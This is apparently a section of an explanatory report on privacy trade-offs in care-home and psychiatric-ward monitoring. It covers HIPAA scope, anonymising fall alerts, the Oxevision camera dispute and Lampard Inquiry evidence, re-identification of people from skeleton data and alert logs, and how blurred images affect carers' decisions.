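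HIPAA doesn't require alerts to be de-identified before they reach the people providing care. Its "minimum necessary" rule generally requires providers to limit the health information they use or share to what they need for the purpose, but it exempts disclosures to another health care provider for treatment. A nursing home can therefore send a resident's name, room and medical history to the doctor it calls after a fall. The exemption doesn't cover use within the home, so the home must still decide what information each staff member needs. It also doesn't cover alerts shown on a corridor screen. HIPAA allows for a visitor accidentally seeing an alert only if the home has taken reasonable precautions, such as turning the screen away from the public.

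HIPAA applies to care providers only if they send health information electronically for standard transactions such as insurance claims. An assisted-living home or home-care agency whose clients all pay privately may therefore not be covered, even though its alerts reveal as much as those of a nursing home that bills Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people. HIPAA also doesn't cover relatives who care for someone at home, and it usually doesn't cover companies that sell fall detectors directly to families. State privacy laws and federal consumer protection law may still apply to those companies.

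## How identifying data is removed from care alerts, and what that costs

A fall sensor has to record something about the resident's body or movements, and its alert has to direct a carer to the right room. A designer can remove the resident's face, name and video before the alert reaches the carer, and delete the log entry later. Each removal protects the resident's privacy, but it may also remove information a carer would have used to judge how urgent the alert was.

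### One alert from sensor to carer

Suppose a camera in Room 12 of the 40-room home detects the fall. The table follows the alert through the system.

| Step | Personal data | How to reduce it | Possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | Video of the resident, including dressing and visitors | Use a sensor that records no picture, or cover the camera | Less detail, or none while the cover is on |
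| Processing | Every frame of the video | Analyse it inside the building and send on only the result | Outside engineers can't investigate errors easily |
| Detection | "Room 12, fall, 2.14 a.m." | Keep this line and discard the frames | Nobody can see what led up to the fall |
| Message | Who fell, and where | Replace the name with a room or a code | Mistakes in matching the code to a room |
| Display | Whatever a bystander can read | Short text on a locked screen, details after login | Seconds spent logging in |
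| Log | A history of the resident's nights | Limit access, set deletion dates, keep only totals | Less evidence for reviewing incidents |
| Reuse for training | Recordings and staff's notes on them | Use fewer clips, without names or codes | Fewer examples of rare events |

Where the video is processed largely determines who outside the home could see the resident. A computer inside the camera can run the detection model and send out one line of text. If the camera sends video to a cloud server instead, the supplier's engineers may be able to watch it, and so may anyone who hacks into the server. But local processing doesn't guarantee that the video is deleted, because the local computer can store it too.

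A coded identifier hides the resident's identity while the alert is being sent. The supplier's server handles only "K7, fall". The carer's phone holds the home's list of codes and displays "Room 12", so carers never need to see the code. Showing a room instead of a name keeps the name from strangers and helps agency nurses, who can find Room 12 but may not know where each resident sleeps.

After staff have responded, fewer people need the details. Role-based access limits each user to the information their job requires. A carer might see tonight's alerts, a manager might see the past month's, and an analyst might work from coded entries or monthly totals.

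Deleting video quickly can remove the examples most useful for training a better detector. A false alert leaves a record because a carer visits the room and finds nothing wrong. A missed fall produces no alert, so the video may be the only evidence of the error, and a short deletion period erases it unless someone reports the fall in time. A supplier that trains its next detector only on logged alerts will therefore have few examples of missed falls, which are the most important ones for improving it.

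But improving a product is a different purpose from caring for the person in the video. NHS England's guidance for psychiatric wards, *Principles for using digital technologies in mental health inpatient treatment and care*, advises against using personal data from such systems for anything except that patient's care. It makes exceptions if the patient, or someone acting lawfully for them, has given informed consent, or if there is another lawful basis.

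### From blurred video to radar

Blurring replaces each point in a picture with an average of the points around it, so small features disappear before large ones. Pixelation has a similar effect. If software reduces a camera view 4 metres wide to 32 pixels across, each pixel covers 12.5 centimetres. A face is then little more than one pixel wide, while an adult lying at full length across the view covers about 14 pixels. The carer can't recognise the person but may still see that someone is lying down.

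A silhouette goes further by filling the person's outline with one colour, which removes the face, skin and clothing. A stick figure removes the outline too. Software estimates the positions of joints such as the shoulders, hips and knees, and draws lines between them. Posture, movement and body proportions remain.

All three usually start from an ordinary camera image, so a clear picture exists at least briefly. Other sensors never record one. A depth sensor measures the distance to each point, which gives the shape of the body without colour, although a detailed depth image can capture the shape of a face. A thermal sensor measures heat, and at low resolution a person appears as a few warm squares. Radar sends out radio waves, and the reflections show where someone is and how they are moving.

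The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates health and social care in England, reports in its *Brief guide* to contactless monitoring that new radar systems show staff a stick person or a dot. A stick person can show whether somebody is upright or horizontal, but a dot on its own shows only which part of the room they are in.

Removing the camera doesn't always reduce the amount of personal data collected. Researchers at Nottingham Trent University combined radar with low-resolution thermal sensors and smart plugs, according to UA.News' *NTU develops home monitoring system without intrusive cameras*, which relays a report by News-Medical. The system performed better with all the sensors than with any one type, though the team tested it only in a simulated home. The thermal sensors distinguish sitting, standing, walking and lying, and the system learns when the resident usually makes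 tea, sleeps and uses appliances. It takes no pictures, but the supplier could learn more about the resident's habits than it would from a fall camera.

A patient can also stop the recording. At the Catharina Hospital in the Netherlands, three cameras watch the head and chest of patients recovering from heart surgery, and software analyses the images around the clock. IO+'s *Smart camera eases pressure on nursing staff* (2026) describes a cord that patients can pull to draw a cover over the cameras, for example while washing or during a family visit. The software can't detect complications while the cover is closed. But patients can see from bed that it is closed, which they can't do with blurring on the nurses' screen.

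### Oxevision in one hospital trust

About half of England's mental health trusts, the public bodies that run psychiatric hospitals, have used a camera system called Oxevision. Its maker, formerly Oxehealth, is now called LIO, and some trusts use that name for the system too. Staff use a camera and an infrared light on the bedroom wall to measure a patient's pulse and breathing without entering the room. The system also sends alerts about where the patient is.

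RDaSH's *Vision based patient monitoring system (VBPMS) policy* describes how a trust in South Yorkshire and North Lincolnshire handles these alerts. The system can report that a patient is getting out of bed, has entered the bathroom or has left the room, or that a second person may have come in. Staff first see a blurred image and use it to decide whether to check in person. They can also replay a blurred clip covering up to five minutes before and after the latest alert. When they take a pulse or breathing reading, they see a live image for no more than 15 seconds.

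Other safeguards control who can see the data. Staff must use their own logins on approved devices, and the system limits them to the functions their role requires and records what they open. It signs them out after 15 minutes without activity. This protects patients' privacy if someone leaves a tablet unattended, but it can slow the response on a quiet night. If alerts came at random, once an hour on average, and nobody used the tablet between alerts, staff would have to log in again for about 78% of them.

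The camera records clear video, which is blurred for display on the screen. The system keeps the clear video for a rolling 24 hours and then permanently deletes it. During that time, the trust can ask LIO for a clear segment to investigate an incident. Afterwards, only blurred footage is available. RDaSH calls the blurred version "anonymised", but staff know whose bedroom it shows, so it is still personal data under the European and British tests described earlier.

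Trusts have also used different settings, so a patient who hears that a hospital uses Oxevision doesn't know how much staff will see. In October 2025, BBC News' *Trust admits 'possible' misuse of monitoring system* reported that staff in Essex could view up to 15 seconds of clear video after an alert.

The South Yorkshire policy requires staff to end an observation if the patient is undressed, having sex or praying, and there is no sign of risk. Staff may have to look to find this out, so the rule limits how long they watch but can't prevent the first glimpse. Blurring that first image would protect the patient's privacy more than the rule does.

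Staff can infer little about a patient's health from an absence of alerts. The system doesn't send alerts about vital signs, even if breathing stops. It also can't detect that someone has moved the bed across the room, which can make its alerts about getting out of bed inaccurate. The trust requires an immediate visit if bedding hides the patient's face or body. Staff who assumed a patient was safe because there were no alerts would be making the same omission error as Skitka's students.

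### The dispute over Oxevision

The system supplements checks by staff, who in high-secure hospitals usually look through a window in the bedroom door every 15 to 30 minutes, according to *A service evaluation of passive remote monitoring technology for patients*. Staff can miss a sudden decline between checks, and measuring vital signs in person can disturb a patient's sleep. LBC's *Use of controversial cameras to monitor mental health patients to be examined* reports that LIO's head of patient safety has cited 1,774 incidents in which the system helped staff respond to patients who might otherwise have come to serious harm. That figure doesn't show how many of those patients staff would have reached in time without the system.

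Opponents object to the recording, to weak consent and to staff using the screen in place of visits. Oppenheim reported in *NHS must stop filming mental health patients in bedrooms* that Camden and Islington trust ended a pilot after female patients and staff complained that constant filming was harming survivors of sexual abuse. In *Why cameras in mental health bedrooms are under scrutiny*, a former patient told Channel 4 News that staff had used the system after she refused consent. She moved her mattress into the bathroom and slept in the shower because it was the only place without a camera. Blurring limits what staff see, but it would not have helped her because she objected to being under a camera at all.

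The Lampard Inquiry, a public inquiry into the deaths of mental health patients in Essex between 2000 and 2023, has examined the system in detail. It has heard that five patients of the Essex trust died by suicide or unexpectedly over two years while the system was monitoring them, according to UA.News' *Families call for ban on cameras in England's psychiatric wards*, relaying a report by The Guardian. Staff had silenced the alarm for one of them, 16-year-old Elise Sebastian. Such cases show that staff can fail to act on the system, but a count of deaths among very ill patients can't establish whether it made deaths more or less likely.

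The Lampard Inquiry's *Summary of Oxevision Comparator Trust Evidence* (2026) shows how differently four other trusts have used the same product.

| Trust | Use by mid-2026 | Consent |
|---|---|---|
| North East London | Ended in most wards; kept in seclusion rooms and rooms for people detained by police | On by default in the remaining rooms |
| Oxford Health | 25 of 26 mental health wards | Off until the patient agrees, with exceptions |
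| East London | Seclusion areas only | No standard process for seeking it |
| South London and Maudsley | None since 2022 | Not sought while in use |

North East London's own review in July 2025 found too little evidence that the system achieved its aims, and little evidence that patients had given informed and voluntary consent. Oxford Health extended its use of the system after an analysis found mostly positive feedback from staff and patients. But that analysis was limited in scope, and the loss of some of the trust's clinical systems made it hard to report outcomes. The two trusts made opposite decisions without strong evidence about patient safety.

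The research is also limited. NHS England cites a systematic review it requested, which found that existing evidence did not support using surveillance technology in these wards to improve safety or care or to reduce costs. One of the Oxevision studies covered by *The use and impact of surveillance-based technology initiatives*, a systematic review of the field, surveyed 12 patients and 6 carers from one women's unit after Oxevision was used in seclusion. In *A response to “Surveillance is not safety”*, Dewa, Hafferty and colleagues (2026) defend their evaluation in a high-secure hospital against its critics, pointing out that it did report patients' paranoia and anxiety.

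In principles published in February 2025, NHS England said hospitals should seek consent from every patient able to give it and never apply a technology to a whole ward as a blanket measure. They should assess the effect on data protection where necessary and record how they will use each patient's data. They should not use technology to make up for low staffing. If there is little good evidence for a product, they should try it out and have it independently evaluated before introducing it widely.

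The mental health network NSUN called the principles vague and objected that they don't oblige hospitals to do anything. In *Our position on Oxevision, the new monitoring system in mental health units* (2023, later updated), the charity Rethink Mental Illness asked hospitals to pause the system until they could show they were following the principles.

Events in Essex partly support NSUN's criticism. The trust changed its consent process in April 2025, apparently in response to the principles, according to counsel's opening in the Lampard Inquiry's *Transcript of Hearing 13 October 2025* (2025). But the trust decided to keep the system off until a patient gives informed consent only after the health service ombudsman ordered it to compensate a patient in March 2026. The campaign group Stop Oxevision cites the trust's board minutes for this decision in *Lampard Inquiry July 2026 hearings about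 vision based monitoring (Oxevision/LIO)* (2026).

Consent to monitoring doesn't give patients full control of their data. RDaSH requires explicit consent before staff switch the system on, but its legal basis for processing the data is its public task of providing care. If a patient withdraws consent, recording normally stops, but the trust may keep what it has already collected for purposes such as care, audit and incident reviews.

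The dispute was unresolved in October 2026. According to UA.News, families' lawyers had asked the inquiry's chair, Kate Lampard, to recommend ending the system's use in psychiatric bedrooms across England, and she was considering whether to issue interim recommendations. The information commissioner had already begun a separate investigation into data protection.

### Recognising people from what remains

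A stick figure has no face, but it still shows the length of a person's legs and the way they walk. *MIRAGE* (Carr, Che and colleagues, 2026) measures how well software can identify people from such figures, using the NTU RGB+D 60 dataset. The dataset contains 56,578 sequences of joint positions from 40 people performing everyday actions. An attacker starts with labelled recordings of all 40 people and tries to identify the person in a new sequence filmed from a different angle. Random guessing would be right 2.5% of the time.

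Carr and colleagues also tested ways of altering the skeletons to hide identity. Their method adds a small correction to each frame, based on how the person has been moving. An older method by Moon and colleagues corrects each frame separately. A third, called retargeting, transfers the movement onto another person's skeleton. In the table, both the attacker's software and the software that recognises actions were trained on the altered data.

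| Data | Right person identified | Right action recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered skeletons | 75.4% | 89.1% |
| Moon and colleagues' method | 69.4% | 88.7% |
| Carr and colleagues' method | 43.4% | 83.9% |
| Retargeting | 12.2% | 55.4% |

All the methods lose some information about the action when they hide identity. Retargeting protects people best, but software then fails to recognise almost half the actions, so it would be a poor basis for care alerts. The newer correction is a better compromise, but the strongest attacker still identified the person in 49.3% of the corrected sequences. Carr and colleagues therefore describe it as reducing identity leakage rather than anonymising the data.

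Tests against unprepared attackers can make a method look much safer than it is. Software trained only on unaltered skeletons identified about 10% of the sequences altered by Carr and colleagues' method. The higher figures come from attackers who had the anonymising program, ran their own recordings through it and trained their software on the results. A supplier that installs the program in thousands of homes should expect someone to obtain a copy, so the higher figures are the better guide to the risk.

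The alteration also disrupts software trained only on unaltered skeletons, reducing action recognition to 37%. A home that altered the data before it reached an existing fall detector could therefore miss many falls. It would be safer to run the detector on the original data inside the building and alter only the copy that leaves.

The dataset has 40 people and the home has 40 rooms, but the percentages don't transfer directly. Residents who use walking frames may be easier to tell apart than the people in the dataset, or illness may change residents' movements so much that old recordings become less useful. Some people in the test were also easier to identify than others, so an average can hide one resident's high risk. The percentages also apply to a set of 40 people. To make results from groups of different sizes easier to interpret, *MIRAGE* (2026), a paper about smart glasses that shares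 the name, reports accuracy together with the rate expected from guessing.

A larger group isn't always enough protection. Carr and colleagues cite earlier work that identified people among 55,541 virtual reality users with 94% accuracy from 100 seconds of head and hand movements. Silhouettes have a similar weakness because they preserve gait. *GaitProtector* (2026) describes the same trade-off for methods that alter silhouettes. Large changes distort the body or its movement, while small ones leave patterns that modern recognition software can exploit. Gait can also contain health information, so the researchers used Scoliosis1K, a clinical dataset, to check whether their altered data was still useful. Altered silhouettes may therefore hide a person's identity but still reveal an illness that affects how they walk.

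The dates in an alert log can identify residents even if the log contains no images. Suppose each of the 40 residents has alerts on 12 random nights a year, and someone reading the coded log knows two nights on which a particular resident had one. There is about a 96% chance that no other resident had alerts on both nights, so the reader can find that resident's code and everything recorded under it. If the log gives only the month, and the two nights fell in different months, about 16 other residents will also match. Removing the day protects residents far more than replacing their names with codes does, but it prevents a manager from checking how staff responded on a particular night.

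### What a blurred image does to the decision

The experiments above measured what software can do with reduced data. They don't show how carers respond to it, so the following points are inferences from arithmetic and from research on other decision aids.

In the pixelated image described earlier, a resident lying at full length is about 14 pixels long. Someone sitting on the floor with their legs out covers roughly 8 pixels in each direction, and someone who has fallen and curled up might too, so a carer could easily confuse the two. Pixelation also removes other clues, such as an expression of pain or blood on the carpet.

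The effect of blurring depends on what carers do when unsure. If they visit whenever the image is unclear, blurring only causes some needless trips. The danger is that a carer stays away because a resident who has fallen appears to be sitting. In the earlier care-home example, 18 of 67 alerts were true, and a visit was worthwhile if the chance that someone needed help was above 5%. An image that looks like sitting would lower the chance to 5% only if such images were seven times as common among residents who don't need help as among those who do. If carers mistook 10% of real falls for sitting, they would need to recognise at least 70% of the false alerts before staying away was justified.

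Before relying on blurred images, a care home could show carers blurred clips of actors falling, sitting down and looking for something under the bed, and count how often they recognise each action. Repeating the test at several levels of blur would show how much detail the system can remove before carers start missing falls.

Seeing movement may help staff recognise a fall more than a sharper image would, because people who lower themselves to the floor usually move more slowly and with more control than people who fall. Oxevision's blurred replay lets staff see what happened before an alert without revealing the patient's face. But a clip of several minutes is too long to watch when a resident may be injured, so the ten seconds before the alert would probably be more useful.

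### Codes, rooms and missing context

A carer who has to look up a code could go to the wrong person. If staff misread the list for 2% of true alerts, they would go to the wrong room each time, and the resident who needed help would wait until someone noticed. When the phone does the matching, the carer could still be sent to the wrong room if two residents had swapped rooms and nobody had updated the list. The Lampard Inquiry summarises a safety assessment by North East London trust that listed the display of the wrong data among Oxevision's risks but judged the risk acceptable.

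A room number is safer than a name for finding someone. If a confused resident falls in a neighbour's bedroom, an alert that names the room's usual occupant could be wrong, but one that gives the room number still sends staff to the right place. Staff need the name afterwards, to check medicines or call the family, and can look it up once they have seen who is there.

Staff may use what they know about a patient to judge which alarms can wait, as the nurses filmed by Bonafide and colleagues seem to have done, so missing context could affect whether they respond at all. An experienced carer can still make that judgement from "Room 12, fall" because they know who lives there, but an agency nurse would not know.

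Suppose 20 of the 67 alerts come from residents who have fallen recently, and 12 of those are true. Only 6 of the other 47 are true. A carer who knows which residents have fallen recently can tell that their alerts are 60% likely to be true and the others 13%, and can go to the likelier emergency first when two alerts arrive together. Without that information, the carer has to treat every alert as 27% likely to be true. The designer could restore the information by adding "recent falls" to the message, preferably after login, because anyone reading over the carer's shoulder would learn something about the resident's health.

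Less context also makes an alert harder to check from the office. Carers might then visit after every alert, since people tend to defer to advice that is hard to verify. Or they might ignore more alerts, as students in the chemical plant simulations did when they couldn't check them. Ignoring more alerts seems more likely where most are false and a busy carer has to walk over to check each one, but that too is an inference.

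A picture doesn't ensure that staff respond, either. Pharmacy Business, apparently writing about Elise Sebastian's case, reports that an inquest found staff had muted and ignored a patient's alert and left her unattended for 28 minutes. The camera was there to help them check on her, but they still had to look at the screen or go to her room.
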